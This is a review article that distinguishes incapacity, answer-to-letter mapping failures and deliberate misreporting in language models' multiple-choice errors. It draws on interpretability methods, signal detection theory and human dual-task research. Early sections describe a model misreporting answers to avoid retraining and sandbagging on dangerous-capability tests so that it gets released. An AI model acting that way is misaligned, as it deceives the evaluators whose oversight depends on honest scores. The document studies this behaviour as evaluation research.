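# Choosing an answer and expressing it: where language models fail, and what human response-selection research predicts

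## Three reasons for a wrong answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers, researchers and governments judge what these models can do largely by asking them questions and counting the right answers. Multiple-choice questions are common in these tests because a computer can mark them by reading a single letter.

A prompt asks which metal is liquid at room temperature and offers (A) iron, (B) copper, (C) mercury and (D) tin. The correct answer is mercury, option C, but the model prints "B". The marking program records an error, which could have at least three different causes.

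One possible reason is incapacity, meaning that the model lacks the knowledge or skill the question needs. In this case, copper came out slightly ahead of the other metals, and the model gave the correct label, "B", for that wrong choice.

The model may instead have selected mercury and then attached the wrong letter to it. In that case, its decision, meaning its selection of an answer by content before that answer takes the requested form, was right. The error occurred in response mapping, the step that turns a decision into the required output, such as a letter, a "Yes" or an action. This is a mapping failure, or output-stage error. Psychologists make a similar distinction in people between selecting a response and carrying it out.

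Finally, the model may have selected mercury and had the letter C available, but printed "B" because a wrong answer served some aim. For instance, the prompt might have stated that developers retrain any model that scores well. This is misreporting, which means giving an answer that conflicts with what the model internally treats as correct, where the conflict serves a purpose.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) points out that the multiple-choice format adds a task, since the model must solve the problem and also output the symbol that stands for the solution. A wrong letter can therefore come from difficulty with the question, the format, or both, and we can't tell which from the letter alone.

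The cause matters first because each one needs a different repair. A model that lacks the fact has to be given it, through further training or a document in the prompt. Teaching the model more chemistry would not fix a mapping failure, but asking for the name of the metal might. Fixing misreporting requires changing whatever makes the wrong answer worth giving. Research on hallucination, the usual word for false statements by language models, makes a related distinction. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) separated errors a model makes because it lacks the knowledge from errors it makes despite having it, and *HACK* (2025) called for remedies that match the cause.

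*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) turns that distinction into a procedure. An evaluator repeats the question with different wording, instructions or sampling settings, without adding hints. If any version brings out the right answer, the knowledge was accessible, and a simple change to the prompt should help. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the model probably needs outside knowledge or retraining. This second conclusion is provisional, because an untried wording might still succeed. The two results also don't correspond to the three causes. A mapping failure that disappears under a new format looks the same as knowledge that the model applies erratically, and a model that consistently misreports what it knows would appear to lack the knowledge.

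The stakes are higher when the test measures a dangerous ability. Suppose the questions are about growing a pathogen, and a developer will release the model if it scores badly. A low score is somewhat reassuring if the model lacks the knowledge. If the low score comes from mapping failures, the model has the knowledge, and a user may get it by asking for a paragraph instead of a letter. Misreporting on such a test is called sandbagging, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) warns that rules based on test scores may systematically underestimate models that do it. *Propensities Please* (2026) observes that underperformance is relative to a model's true ability, which the evaluator may not know.

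### From prompt to printed letter

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token occupies one position in a sequence and enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates the vector at every position. The model's internal state at a given position and layer is the vector that layer produces for that position.

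Layers add to these states and do not overwrite them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling, as

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ stands for the states after layer l. The literature calls this running sum the residual stream. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the state at each position separately and often does the work of retrieving facts. Attention moves information between positions. Each position computes a "query", and every position it can draw on supplies a "key" and a "value". The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value receives, and the weighted sum of the values goes into the state of the position that issued the query.

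A position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. In the metals question, the state at "iron" therefore contains nothing about mercury, and no comparison of all four options can be complete until the prompt has reached tin. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) draws the general consequence: only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the model's next token depends on the state there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the final step as

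p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h))

where h is the last position's state after the final layer. LN rescales that state, the matrix W assigns a score, or logit, to every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

When the prompt ends in "Answer: (", the model gives every possible next token a probability, including the letters A to D. The program prints the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. If it draws at random and the model gives "C" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.3, it will print "B" about three times in ten, so it is worth checking the probabilities as well as the printed letter. For "C" to be the most probable token, information about which option is right has to reach the last position and raise the score of that option's letter. The model can fail to choose mercury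 before that happens, or it can choose mercury but fail to link it to the letter.

Written reasoning changes the situation, because the model no longer has to answer at once. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the probability of a text as a product, in which each token depends on all the tokens before it:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

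The program adds each token to the text before computing the next one. A model that writes out its working can therefore use intermediate results when computing later tokens, and it does much more computation before it reaches the letter. An evaluator can also read the working. But the working affects the letter only by shifting probabilities, which doesn't guarantee that the two will agree, so a model can write that mercury is the liquid metal and then print "B".

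### Reading and changing internal states

Because the same letter can have several causes, researchers also measure what happens inside the network. They train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from the network's internal states. The term comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which fitted a linear classifier to each layer without changing the network.

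To probe for the right option, a researcher would run a model on many four-option questions, record the state vector r at a chosen layer and position for each option, and label the option right or wrong. Training then finds weights w and a constant b such that

σ(w · r + b)

comes out near 1 for right options and near 0 for wrong ones, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Questions held back from training show whether the probe has found something general.

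Most probes are deliberately linear. As *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) explains, a linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary in the space of states can separate the two classes. A more flexible classifier might compute the answer from information in the states, in which case its success would reveal little about the model.

A successful linear probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) is an early review of such limits, and Barez and colleagues add that a poor probe result does not prove the information absent. If a probe reads "mercury" from a model that printed "B", that is evidence against simple ignorance, but the model may never have selected mercury. A probe trained on correct answers learns to detect the truth, so detecting the model's choice calls for training on the model's own answers instead.

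Activation patching directly tests whether the model uses information in its internal states. The researcher takes two prompts, such as the original metals question, where the right letter is C, and a version with copper and mercury swapped, where it is B. Suppose the model answers both correctly. The researcher records the internal states from the original ("clean") run, then runs the altered ("corrupted") prompt, replaces the state at one layer and position with the recorded one, and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. If the output moves from "B" towards "C", the patched state carries something that influences which letter the model gives.

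*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Copying clean states into the corrupted run shows which states are sufficient to restore the original behaviour. Copying corrupted states into the clean run shows which ones the behaviour needs. Wong and colleagues express the effect of the clean-to-corrupted transplant as a fraction:

faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

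Each term is the logit of the clean prompt's answer in that run. If the logit of "C" is 8 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 6.5 after patching, then patching has restored 4.5 of the 6 points lost, or 0.75. A result near zero is harder to interpret because another route through the network may carry the same information.

Researchers usually compare probes and other scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right option has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect separation, and anything below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank wrong options above right ones. The calculation doesn't use a threshold for separating yes from no, so an AUROC of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of yes-or-no verdicts would be right.

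### Telling apart versus leaning one way

In many tests, a model must give a verdict, such as "True" or "False", and the percentage of correct answers can be very misleading. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, splits performance into sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells two classes apart, and the criterion is how far the judge leans towards one answer. The theory assumes that every statement produces some amount of evidence, and that the judge says "True" when the evidence passes a threshold.

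A hit is a "True" to a true statement, and a false alarm is a "True" to a false one. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell the classes apart, and a positive c means that the judge leans towards "False".

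Suppose a judge sees 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, and answers "True" to 160 of the true ones and one of the false ones. Then z(0.16) = −0.99 and z(0.001) = −3.09, which gives d′ = 2.10 and c = 2.04. The table compares this judge with another that favors neither answer but can hardly tell true from false.

| Judge | Hits | False alarms | Correct | d′ | c | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
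| Discriminates well, nearly always says "False" | 160 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 | 58% | 2.10 | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| Discriminates poorly, no lean | 580 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 58% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.61 |

Both judges are right 58% of the time. The judge with the lean answers "False" to 92% of all statements, but 160 of its 161 "True" verdicts are correct. Moving its threshold to the neutral point would raise its accuracy to about 85% without improving its ability to tell true statements from false ones. The other judge has no lean, so moving its threshold would not help. The AUROC values are calculated from d′ as AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. This formula and the claim that d′ is independent of the lean hold exactly only if the evidence for both classes follows normal curves of equal width.

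A lean alone cannot push d′ below zero, because it moves the threshold equally for all statements. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, therefore takes a reliably negative value as a sign that the evidence behind the answers is in the wrong order. Stanislaw and Todorov note that, apart from sampling error, negative values can also occur when people respond "yes" when they mean "no" and vice versa, which is a mapping failure.

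The formulas don't work for a judge that never says "True", because z(0) is infinite. For a language model, Laubrock instead uses the difference between the log probabilities of the two answer words as a graded score, computes its AUROC, and converts the result with d′ = √2 · z(AUROC). This can reveal good discrimination even when the model's printed verdict never changes.

### Where the fault might lie

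Researchers disagree about which part of the process causes wrong answers. Wong and colleagues propose that a model answering a multiple-choice question first selects an option by its content and only later connects it to a letter, so it could choose the right option and still output the wrong letter. A second view is that the model makes the wrong decision, either because it lacks what it needs to answer the question or, as Laubrock argues, because it represents the relevant information but reads it out badly. A third view is that the model has the right answer but reports a different one to serve an aim.

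## What human experiments show about selecting a response

The view that a model first chooses an answer and then attaches a letter to it resembles an old account of how people respond. Suppose someone has to press the left key when a light is red and the right key when it is green. On the stage account, the person perceives the light, selects the key assigned to its color, and then presses it. Psychologists call the middle stage response selection.

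Someone can see that the light is red and still choose the wrong key. Response selection in this task is therefore closer to a model's response mapping than to its decision, which corresponds to judging that the light is red. The match is loose because experiments on people place some kinds of judging and remembering in the same stage as choosing a key. This research also doesn't cover people who hide what they know. Psychologists study them with tests for feigned inability and the concealed information test.

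### Timing the stages

Psychologists can't observe the stages directly, so they infer them from reaction time, the interval between a stimulus and the response to it. In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders compared three tasks. A simple reaction has one stimulus and one response. A go/no-go reaction has several stimuli, but the person responds to only one of them. In a choice reaction, every stimulus has its own response. Donders reasoned that a go/no-go reaction requires telling stimuli apart, and that a choice reaction also requires selecting a response. If the three tasks take 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds (ms), telling the stimuli apart takes 40 ms and selection takes 50 ms.

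The subtraction works only if adding a stage leaves the others unchanged. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, a review by Pashler (1994), presents evidence against this. Simple reactions are very sensitive to uncertainty about when the stimulus will appear, and distraction slows them more than it slows choice reactions. That should not happen if a simple reaction is just a choice reaction with a stage removed.

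In 1969 the psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed making a task harder in two ways, separately and together, instead of removing a stage. Suppose dimming a light adds 30 ms to the response time and scrambling the assignment of lights to keys adds 60 ms. If the two changes affect different stages, applying both should add 90 ms. If applying both adds 130 ms, they probably affect a stage in common. Experiments with two overlapping tasks extend this logic and can show which stages of one task delay the other.

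### Two responses in quick succession

When two stimuli arrive close together and each needs a quick response, people respond to the second one late. The shorter the gap between the stimuli, the longer the delay. This delay is called the psychological refractory period, after the brief interval in which a neuron that has just fired will not fire again. It occurs even when one response uses the hand and the other uses the voice, a foot or the eyes, so competition between fingers cannot explain it.

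According to the bottleneck model, people can perceive one stimulus while dealing with another, but they can select only one response at a time. Let A, B and C be the durations of perception, selection and execution, with a number for the task, and let SOA (stimulus onset asynchrony) be the gap between the stimuli. The reaction time for task 2 is then

RT2 = max(A1 + B1, SOA + A2) + B2 + C2 − SOA

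Measured from the first stimulus, selection for task 1 ends at A1 + B1 and perception for task 2 ends at SOA + A2. Selection for task 2 starts at the later of these two times. The formula subtracts the SOA because RT2 is measured from the second stimulus. *Dual-task Interference When a Response is Not Required*, by Van Selst and Johnston, adds a term to the formula for the time needed to switch between the tasks.

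Suppose that in both tasks perception takes 100 ms, selection 150 ms and execution 100 ms. Either task alone takes 350 ms. With an SOA of 50 ms, perception for task 2 ends at 150 ms, but selection for task 1 doesn't end until 250 ms. Selection for task 2 must therefore wait 100 ms, and RT2 is 250 + 150 + 100 − 50 = 450 ms. This wait makes the model testable, because lengthening task 2's perception by up to 100 ms should leave RT2 unchanged, while lengthening its selection should increase RT2 by the full amount.

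| Change to the tasks | RT1 | RT2 at an SOA of 50 ms | RT2 at an SOA of 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 450 | 350 |
| 50 ms more perception in task 2 | 350 | 450 | 400 |
| 50 ms more selection in task 2 | 350 | 500 | 400 |
| 50 ms more selection in task 1 | 400 | 500 | 350 |
| 50 ms more execution in task 1 | 400 | 450 | 350 |

Pashler compares this to a bank with one teller. A customer who is slow to fill out a deposit slip loses no time if the teller is still busy with someone else, but a slow conversation with the teller always makes the visit longer.

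Experiments largely support these predictions. Several found that dimming the second stimulus slows the response less when the gap is short, as it should if the extra perceptual processing happens during the idle time. McCann and Johnston tested selection in 1992 with a second task that, as Pashler reports, was to press a key according to the size of a shape. They assigned sizes to keys in order in one condition and shuffled the assignment in the other. Shuffling slowed responses by about 60 ms at both short and long gaps. The shapes and keys were the same in both conditions, so the extra time came from working out which key went with which shape.

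Pashler and Christian had people answer the first stimulus with either one keypress or three. Three keypresses took about 489 ms longer to finish than one, but delayed the spoken response to the second stimulus by only 64 ms. Once a person has selected a response, then, producing it hardly delays another task. Pashler concedes that the 64 ms delay needs explaining, and suggests that people occasionally have to correct a keypress sequence, which uses the bottleneck again.

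The bottleneck also affects more than choosing which key to press. When Carrier and Pashler had people recall the partner of a memorized word as the second task, the first task delayed the recall itself. Other experiments found similar delays when people mentally rotated a character or compared two boxes of nearly equal width. But people could find a familiar target in a display almost as accurately while selecting a response to a tone as they could afterwards. The evidence points to a limit on central processing that includes more than response selection.

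How much a first stimulus interferes depends on what the person has to do with it. In Pashler's review, a stimulus that needs no response slows a choice reaction very little. Remembering a short list during a task has a modest effect, and steady finger tapping has almost none on tasks that use another kind of response.

Van Selst and Johnston tested an intermediate case in which people must classify the first stimulus but only sometimes respond to it. Twenty students heard a tone that was higher or lower than a reference tone. They pressed one of two keys if it was higher and did nothing if it was lower. They also saw a letter and pressed a pedal to show whether it was an A or an H. Shortening the gap between the tone and the letter from 1,142 to 43 ms slowed the pedal response by 461 ms when the tone required a keypress and by 232 ms when it did not. Judging the tone was therefore enough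 to delay the pedal response, and having to press a key roughly doubled the delay.

### Disputes about the bottleneck

Meyer and Kieras accept that these delays occur but argue that people can select two responses at once. In their account, people postpone one task strategically. Experimenters usually tell them to answer the first stimulus first, and holding back the other task is a safe way to comply. If so, the delay should disappear with enough practice and different instructions.

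*Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, 2001) reports such a result. Eight students said "one", "two" or "three" to a low, medium or high tone, and pressed one of three keys to show where a circle appeared. On some trials the tone and the circle came at the same time. The instructions gave both tasks equal priority, and fast correct responses earned money. After five sessions, with about 2,000 trials per task, doing both tasks at once slowed the keypress by 4 ms and the spoken response by 11 ms, and neither difference was statistically reliable.

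The same students then did the two tasks under the usual instructions, with the spoken response always first. The interference returned, and errors on the keypress task rose from 2.6% at the longest gap to 12% at the shortest. Practice had evidently not made the keypress task immune to interference, and the instructions strongly affected how much occurred.

Defenders of the bottleneck can explain the tiny slowdowns by arguing that the two selections happened at different times. The keypresses took about 280 ms and the spoken responses about 450 ms. Suppose that people selected the key between 100 and 150 ms after the stimuli appeared, and the word between 200 and 300 ms. Neither selection would have to wait for the other, even though only one could happen at a time. Practice makes this more likely because it shortens the stages.

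Schumacher and colleagues anticipated this reply. They trained 11 new students with a scrambled assignment of circle positions to fingers, which made the keypress task as slow as the tone task. After six sessions, five students had almost no interference, two had a moderate amount and four still had a lot. This makes it less plausible that the two selections happened at different times by chance, but equal total times do not guarantee that the selection stages coincided. The result also shows that averages can hide large differences between people.

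Tombu (2003), in *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing*, argued that confounds in such experiments may have concealed some of the interference. Interference was statistically significant in two experiments that reduced the confounds. But a significant effect can be small. A reliable 20 ms delay would count against perfect time-sharing but would still be far shorter than the delays people show without practice.

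In Van Selst and Johnston's go/no-go experiment, a low tone needed no response, so there was nothing to put in order and the students had no strategic reason to delay the pedal press. They still delayed it by 232 ms. The strategic account does not predict a delay of this size without an added assumption, such as that the students needed time to find out whether a response was due before they could relax the order.

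Tombu and Jolicœur set out another alternative, capacity sharing, in 2003. In their account, people can select two responses at once, but both selections draw on a limited capacity and therefore slow down. If each runs at half speed while both are under way, then with the durations from the worked example and an SOA of 50 ms, task 1 does its first 50 ms of selection alone, and the remaining 100 ms of work takes 200 ms. RT1 rises from 350 to 450 ms. RT2 is also 450 ms, the same as in the bottleneck model, so the way to distinguish the two theories is to test whether task 1 slows down as well.

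Often it does not, but experimenters usually give task 1 priority, so people might devote all their capacity to it. Pashler instead asked people to divide their capacity equally between the tasks. Some produced both responses together in a fixed rhythm, but most completed one response clearly before the other, which fits a bottleneck better than an even split. In 2009, Ruthruff, Johnston and Remington rewarded people for working on both tasks in parallel, and the responses still came out serially. A bottleneck remains the better explanation for tasks with little practice, although capacity sharing can produce the same results if people give all their capacity to one task at a time.

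In the bottleneck and capacity-sharing accounts, two tasks compete for central processing. Meyer and Kieras argue that the tasks don't have to compete, and attribute the interference between them mainly to cautious scheduling and too little practice. For the comparison with language models, this dispute matters less than the finding that slower selection in one task delays the other, while slower execution has little effect on it.

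### When the response does not fit the stimulus

Shuffling the keys slowed people in McCann and Johnston's experiment because the shuffled assignment was less natural. Psychologists call this naturalness stimulus-response compatibility. In the standard demonstration, from 1953, Fitts and Seeger paired several light displays with several response panels. People were faster and more accurate when the panel's layout matched the display's, and no display or panel was best in every combination.

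The follow-up by Fitts and Deininger (1954), *S-R Compatibility*, kept the panel constant and changed which response went with which stimulus. One hundred students each held a stylus at the center of eight paths arranged like the spokes of a wheel, and moved it along one path as soon as a stimulus appeared. The stimuli were lights in a circle, clock times such as 1:30, lights in a row, or first names. Some students had the most natural assignment, in which the top light or "12:00" meant moving up. Others had a mirrored assignment, with left and right exchanged, or a random one. Names have no natural direction, so their assignment was always random. Each cell of the table gives the average reaction time and the percentage of errors.

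| Stimuli | Natural | Mirrored | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights in a circle | 0.39 s, 1.9% | 0.54 s, 4.4% | 1.11 s, 15.1% |
| Clock times | 0.68 s, 5.0% | 0.78 s, 7.2% | 0.89 s, 10.0% |
| Lights in a row | 0.79 s, 12.4% | 0.84 s, 15.5% | 1.24 s, 13.8% |
| First names | not possible | not possible | 0.82 s, 11.9% |

With the natural assignment, people performed best on the circle of lights. With a random assignment, they took almost three times as long to respond to it and made eight times as many errors, which was worse than their performance with the names. A strong natural association therefore helps only when the assignment follows it, and otherwise hurts performance. Fitts and Deininger conclude that the assignment matters much less where the natural association is weak. The row of lights only partly fits this conclusion, because a random assignment made responses much slower but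 barely changed the number of errors.

The mirrored circle is the closest condition to a reversed "True" and "False". Mirroring raised errors from 1.9% to 4.4% and slowed people by about 150 ms, but they were still faster and more accurate than those who responded to names. People can apply a reversal as a single rule, but they have to remember eight arbitrary pairs one by one. The effect of a reversal should therefore be measured against the natural assignment of the same responses, because a comparison with neutral symbols mixes this effect with the effort of remembering arbitrary pairs.

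To isolate central processes, researchers often hold the stimuli and responses constant and change only the mapping between them (Hazeltine and Schumacher, 2016). For example, a left arrow can call for a left keypress in one condition and a right keypress in the other. The arrows are equally easy to see and the keys equally easy to press in both conditions, so a difference in performance must come from processes between seeing the arrow and pressing the key.

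A stimulus can also interfere through a property that has nothing to do with the task, such as its location. In 1967, Simon and Rudell played the word "left" or "right" into one ear, and people pressed the key that the word named. They were slower when the word "left" came through the right ear. Psychologists call this the Simon effect. The usual explanation is that the sound's location activates the response on that side, which then competes with the correct one.

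Kornblum, Hasbroucq and Osman brought these findings together in *Dimensional overlap* (1990). They treat the possible stimuli as one category and the possible responses as another, and ask whether the two share a dimension, such as left and right. If they do, some assignments of stimuli to responses are compatible and others incompatible; otherwise, the distinction doesn't apply. The shared dimension may be the one the person has to judge, as with the arrows, or an irrelevant one, as in the Simon effect.

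The same analysis can apply to words. When someone judges whether statements are true and answers "True" or "False", the responses share a dimension with the judgment, so swapping the two words creates an incompatible assignment. If the responses are "blue" and "green" instead, they share no dimension with the judgment, and swapping them should make little difference once the person has learned the new assignment.

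Alternating between rules can itself slow people down. In experiments from 1927 that Pashler describes, Jersild had people alternate between two tasks that required different responses to the same stimuli. One such pair is reading a number aloud and adding six to it before saying the result. Each task took hundreds of milliseconds longer when people alternated than when they repeated either task. An experiment that mixes normal and reversed trials may therefore measure the difficulty of switching as well as that of the reversal.

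### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Before Fitts and Deininger's experiment began, students studied a diagram that matched each stimulus to a direction, then had to draw the correct arrow for every stimulus from memory, twice in a row without an error. The instructions asked for no more than about 1 error in 16 trials, but the group whose circle of lights was randomly matched to directions moved the stylus the wrong way on 20.5% of the first day's trials. These students knew the rule when they had time to write it down, but applying it at speed was much harder. Practice had halved their errors by the second day.

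People can fail to apply a rule they know for reasons other than time pressure. In 1996, Duncan and colleagues described one such failure, which they called goal neglect. People watched pairs of characters flash by and read aloud the letters on one side only. Late in each sequence, a plus or minus sign indicated which side to read from next. Some people ignored the sign trial after trial, although they could say afterwards what it meant. This was most common in people with frontal lobe damage and in healthy people with low scores on reasoning tests.

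Young children can show a similar split. In 1996, Zelazo, Frye and Rapus asked three-year-olds to sort picture cards by color and then by shape. Many kept sorting by color. When the experimenter asked where a given shape should go in the shape game, the same children often pointed to the correct place but then put the next card in the wrong one.

Munakata and Yerys challenged this interpretation in 2001. A question about where the trucks go mentions only shape, while a card showing a red truck has a shape and a color that call for different places. When they asked questions that mentioned both, the gap between answering and sorting largely disappeared. The children may have grasped the new rule well enough to answer an easy question but not to sort a hard card. Stating a rule correctly is therefore weaker evidence of full knowledge than it seems, unless the question is as demanding as the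 action.

In research on everyday accidents, Donald Norman, in a 1981 article on slips, and James Reason, in the 1990 book *Human Error*, draw a related distinction between slips and mistakes. A slip is an action that departs from what the person intended, such as pouring orange juice into one's coffee. A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows a wrong plan, such as taking the wrong road in the belief that it leads home. People tend to notice slips sooner because the result conflicts with an intention they still have. A mistake matches the person's intention, so checking the action against the plan won't reveal the error.

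In language models, a mapping failure resembles a slip, and an error from incapacity resembles a mistake. Misreporting is neither, because the wrong answer is intended.

### Five predictions for language models

Applying these results to language models is an inference from humans to a very different kind of system. Most obviously, a model has no reaction time within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, because easy and hard questions go through the same number of layers. Any difficulty in selecting a response must therefore show up as a lower probability for the right token or as more errors. The most distinctive evidence for the human bottleneck, that extra time spent on perception is absorbed into idle time, has no direct counterpart. When a model writes out its reasoning, the number of tokens is at best a rough substitute for time.

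A model also has no motor stage. Random sampling can produce an unlikely letter, which is a little like a person hitting the wrong key, but evaluators can prevent this by always taking the most probable token. The remaining errors correspond to selection errors in people.

A transformer processes many positions in parallel, so there is no obvious reason for it to handle one task at a time. Two tasks might still compete at the last position, where a single state has to determine the next token. We can't infer whether they do from the refractory period in people, so this has to be tested in transformers.

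With these reservations, the human results suggest five predictions.

1. **Reversed mappings cost accuracy while the decision survives.** If a prompt asks a model to print "False" for true statements and "True" for false ones, it should make more errors than with the natural assignment. A measure of its decision that does not depend on these two words should stay about the same. If that measure falls as well, the reversed instruction has disturbed the judgment itself.

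2. **The cost depends on overlap in meaning between the judgment and the response.** Exchanging "True" and "False" should do more harm than exchanging two neutral symbols, such as "@" and "#". The comparison has to be between the two assignments of each pair, because a model may find neutral symbols harder overall for the same reason that people found names harder than mirrored lights.

3. **A second task that needs its own response interferes more than one that only adds input.** Answering two questions should reduce accuracy more than answering one question while the other merely stands in the prompt. The prompts should be of equal length, since extra text could do harm by itself. Classifying the extra material without reporting the result should fall in between, as it did for the students who heard low tones.

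4. **A correct statement of the rule can coexist with wrong action.** A model may explain a reversed assignment correctly and still print the wrong word. As with the children, the question about the rule should include the same conflict as the task, or the model may pass it with only a partial grasp.

5. **Slips are corrected easily on review.** If a model formed the right decision and printed the wrong word, asking it to check the answer against the rule should often repair the error. The same request should help much less when the model lacks the knowledge. The evaluator also has to count how often the model changes correct answers, because a model that reverses its answer whenever someone asks it to check would appear to correct every slip.

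## The view that models choose first and map afterwards

The predictions from human research make sense only if a language model's decision is separate from the letter or word it prints. Multiple-choice questions offer the best evidence for this, because researchers can change the letters without changing the answers. If choosing an answer and mapping it to a letter are separate computations, some models should be able to choose without being able to map, and information about the choice should appear inside the network before information about the letter.

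### Choosing without the letter

In most early tests of language models, evaluators gave the model only the question, calculated the probability of each candidate answer as a continuation, and took the most probable one. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, compared this with listing the options and asking for a letter. Listing the options lets the model compare them and removes the advantage of commonly worded answers. But it also requires what they call symbol binding, the ability to link an option's text to its letter.

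GPT-3, a model from 2020, shows how this can fail. When the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, its most probable answer was "A", for pizza. When pizza and French beans swapped places, its most probable answer was still "A", which now stood for French beans.

To measure symbol binding, Robinson and colleagues present a question with its n options in every possible order and record which answer text the model picks each time. The proportion of plurality agreement, or PPA, is

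PPA = (number of orders in which the model picks its most frequent answer) / n!

Four options have 24 possible orders. If a model picks mercury in 18 of them, its PPA is 0.75. A model that always prints "A" picks each metal in six orders and scores 0.25. PPA does not depend on correctness, so a model that picks copper in every order scores 1. A low score is harder to interpret because a model that cannot tell the metals apart may also switch between them.

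On 100 school science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 0.25. Codex and the largest InstructGPT model, versions of GPT-3 trained further on code and on following instructions, were about twice as consistent as GPT-3. Answering with letters raised the accuracy of both models but lowered GPT-3's. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison of three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on MMLU, a test that ranges from high-school biology to professional accounting. Chance is 25% throughout the table, and sizes are in billions of parameters.

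| Model | Test | Correct, scored by answer text | Correct, scored by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenBookQA (science) | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT | OpenBookQA | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | OpenBookQA | 65.6% | 83.0% |
| Chinchilla 1B | MMLU | 27% | 25% |
| Chinchilla 7B | MMLU | 32% | 26% |
| Chinchilla 70B | MMLU | 65% | 68% |

The 7B Chinchilla did noticeably better than chance only when the evaluators scored the answer texts. Even then it was seven points above chance, which shows little knowledge, but a simpler test supports the same reading. The models had to pick which of four listed words was the same as a given word, which requires no factual knowledge, and the 1B and 7B models performed at chance. They spread their probability evenly over the four letters, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not which one.

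In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a similar test from colors. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and lists four colors with letters. Every model they tested scored 100% when it could answer in words, so they attribute errors with letters to the format. Olmo 7B is an open model with published copies from different stages of training. Its accuracy on the lettered version rose from near chance to nearly 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. Some of these copies still did poorly on harder tests, so the format and the subject matter are learned separately.

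These results show that models can have the knowledge but lack the mapping, but they don't establish that a model selected the right option before it printed the wrong letter. Naming a color from the prompt does not require comparing four options, and a model that fails with letters may never make that comparison.

### How the letter reaches the output

Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The 70B Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 of the heads and 13 of the MLPs accounted for 80% of the total direct push towards the right letter. When they copied the outputs of these 45 components from the run on one question into the run on another, the model's output mostly switched to the first question's right letter.

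Some of the 32 heads are called correct letter heads. At the last position, these heads attend to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's score. In the metals question, they would attend to "C". But "C" comes before "mercury" in the prompt, so the information that this is the right option must come from elsewhere. Heads called content gatherers appear to supply it. They attend from the last position to the end of the right option's text, and the information they copy from there shapes the queries of the correct letter heads. If so, the model finds the right option by its content and then looks up its letter.

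This argument has a gap, because the state at "D" comes after mercury and can record that the right option has already appeared. A head could therefore find the letter by elimination, without a separate choice, and Lieberum and colleagues think that at least one head may do so. The letter lookup also does not fully generalize to other labels. The researchers could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss for the letters A to D, but with random capitals this version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With numbers as labels, the model did badly and the heads contributed almost nothing.

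Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similarly small number of important heads in open models. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, a single head in layer 24 largely determined which letter the model produced, and later layers raised that letter's probability. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right label only at layer 29. One explanation they offer is that layer 24 encodes the right option's place in the list and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that place.

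Other studies find different degrees of separation between the two jobs. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that attend mainly to the texts of the options and carry information about which option to pick, much like Chinchilla's content gatherers. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a model that takes images as well as text has to give the letter of the next panel in a picture. Replacing the outputs of the heads that read the panel with those from another picture made the model give the other picture's letter in 100% of cases. The choice of panel was not confined to a similarly small set of heads. Switching off up to 64 of the heads most involved in it left the answer unchanged at least 87% of the time. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024), by contrast, describes heads that select an option's label according to the option's meaning and copy it to the output, so both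 steps may take place in one head.

### A choice that is readable before its letter

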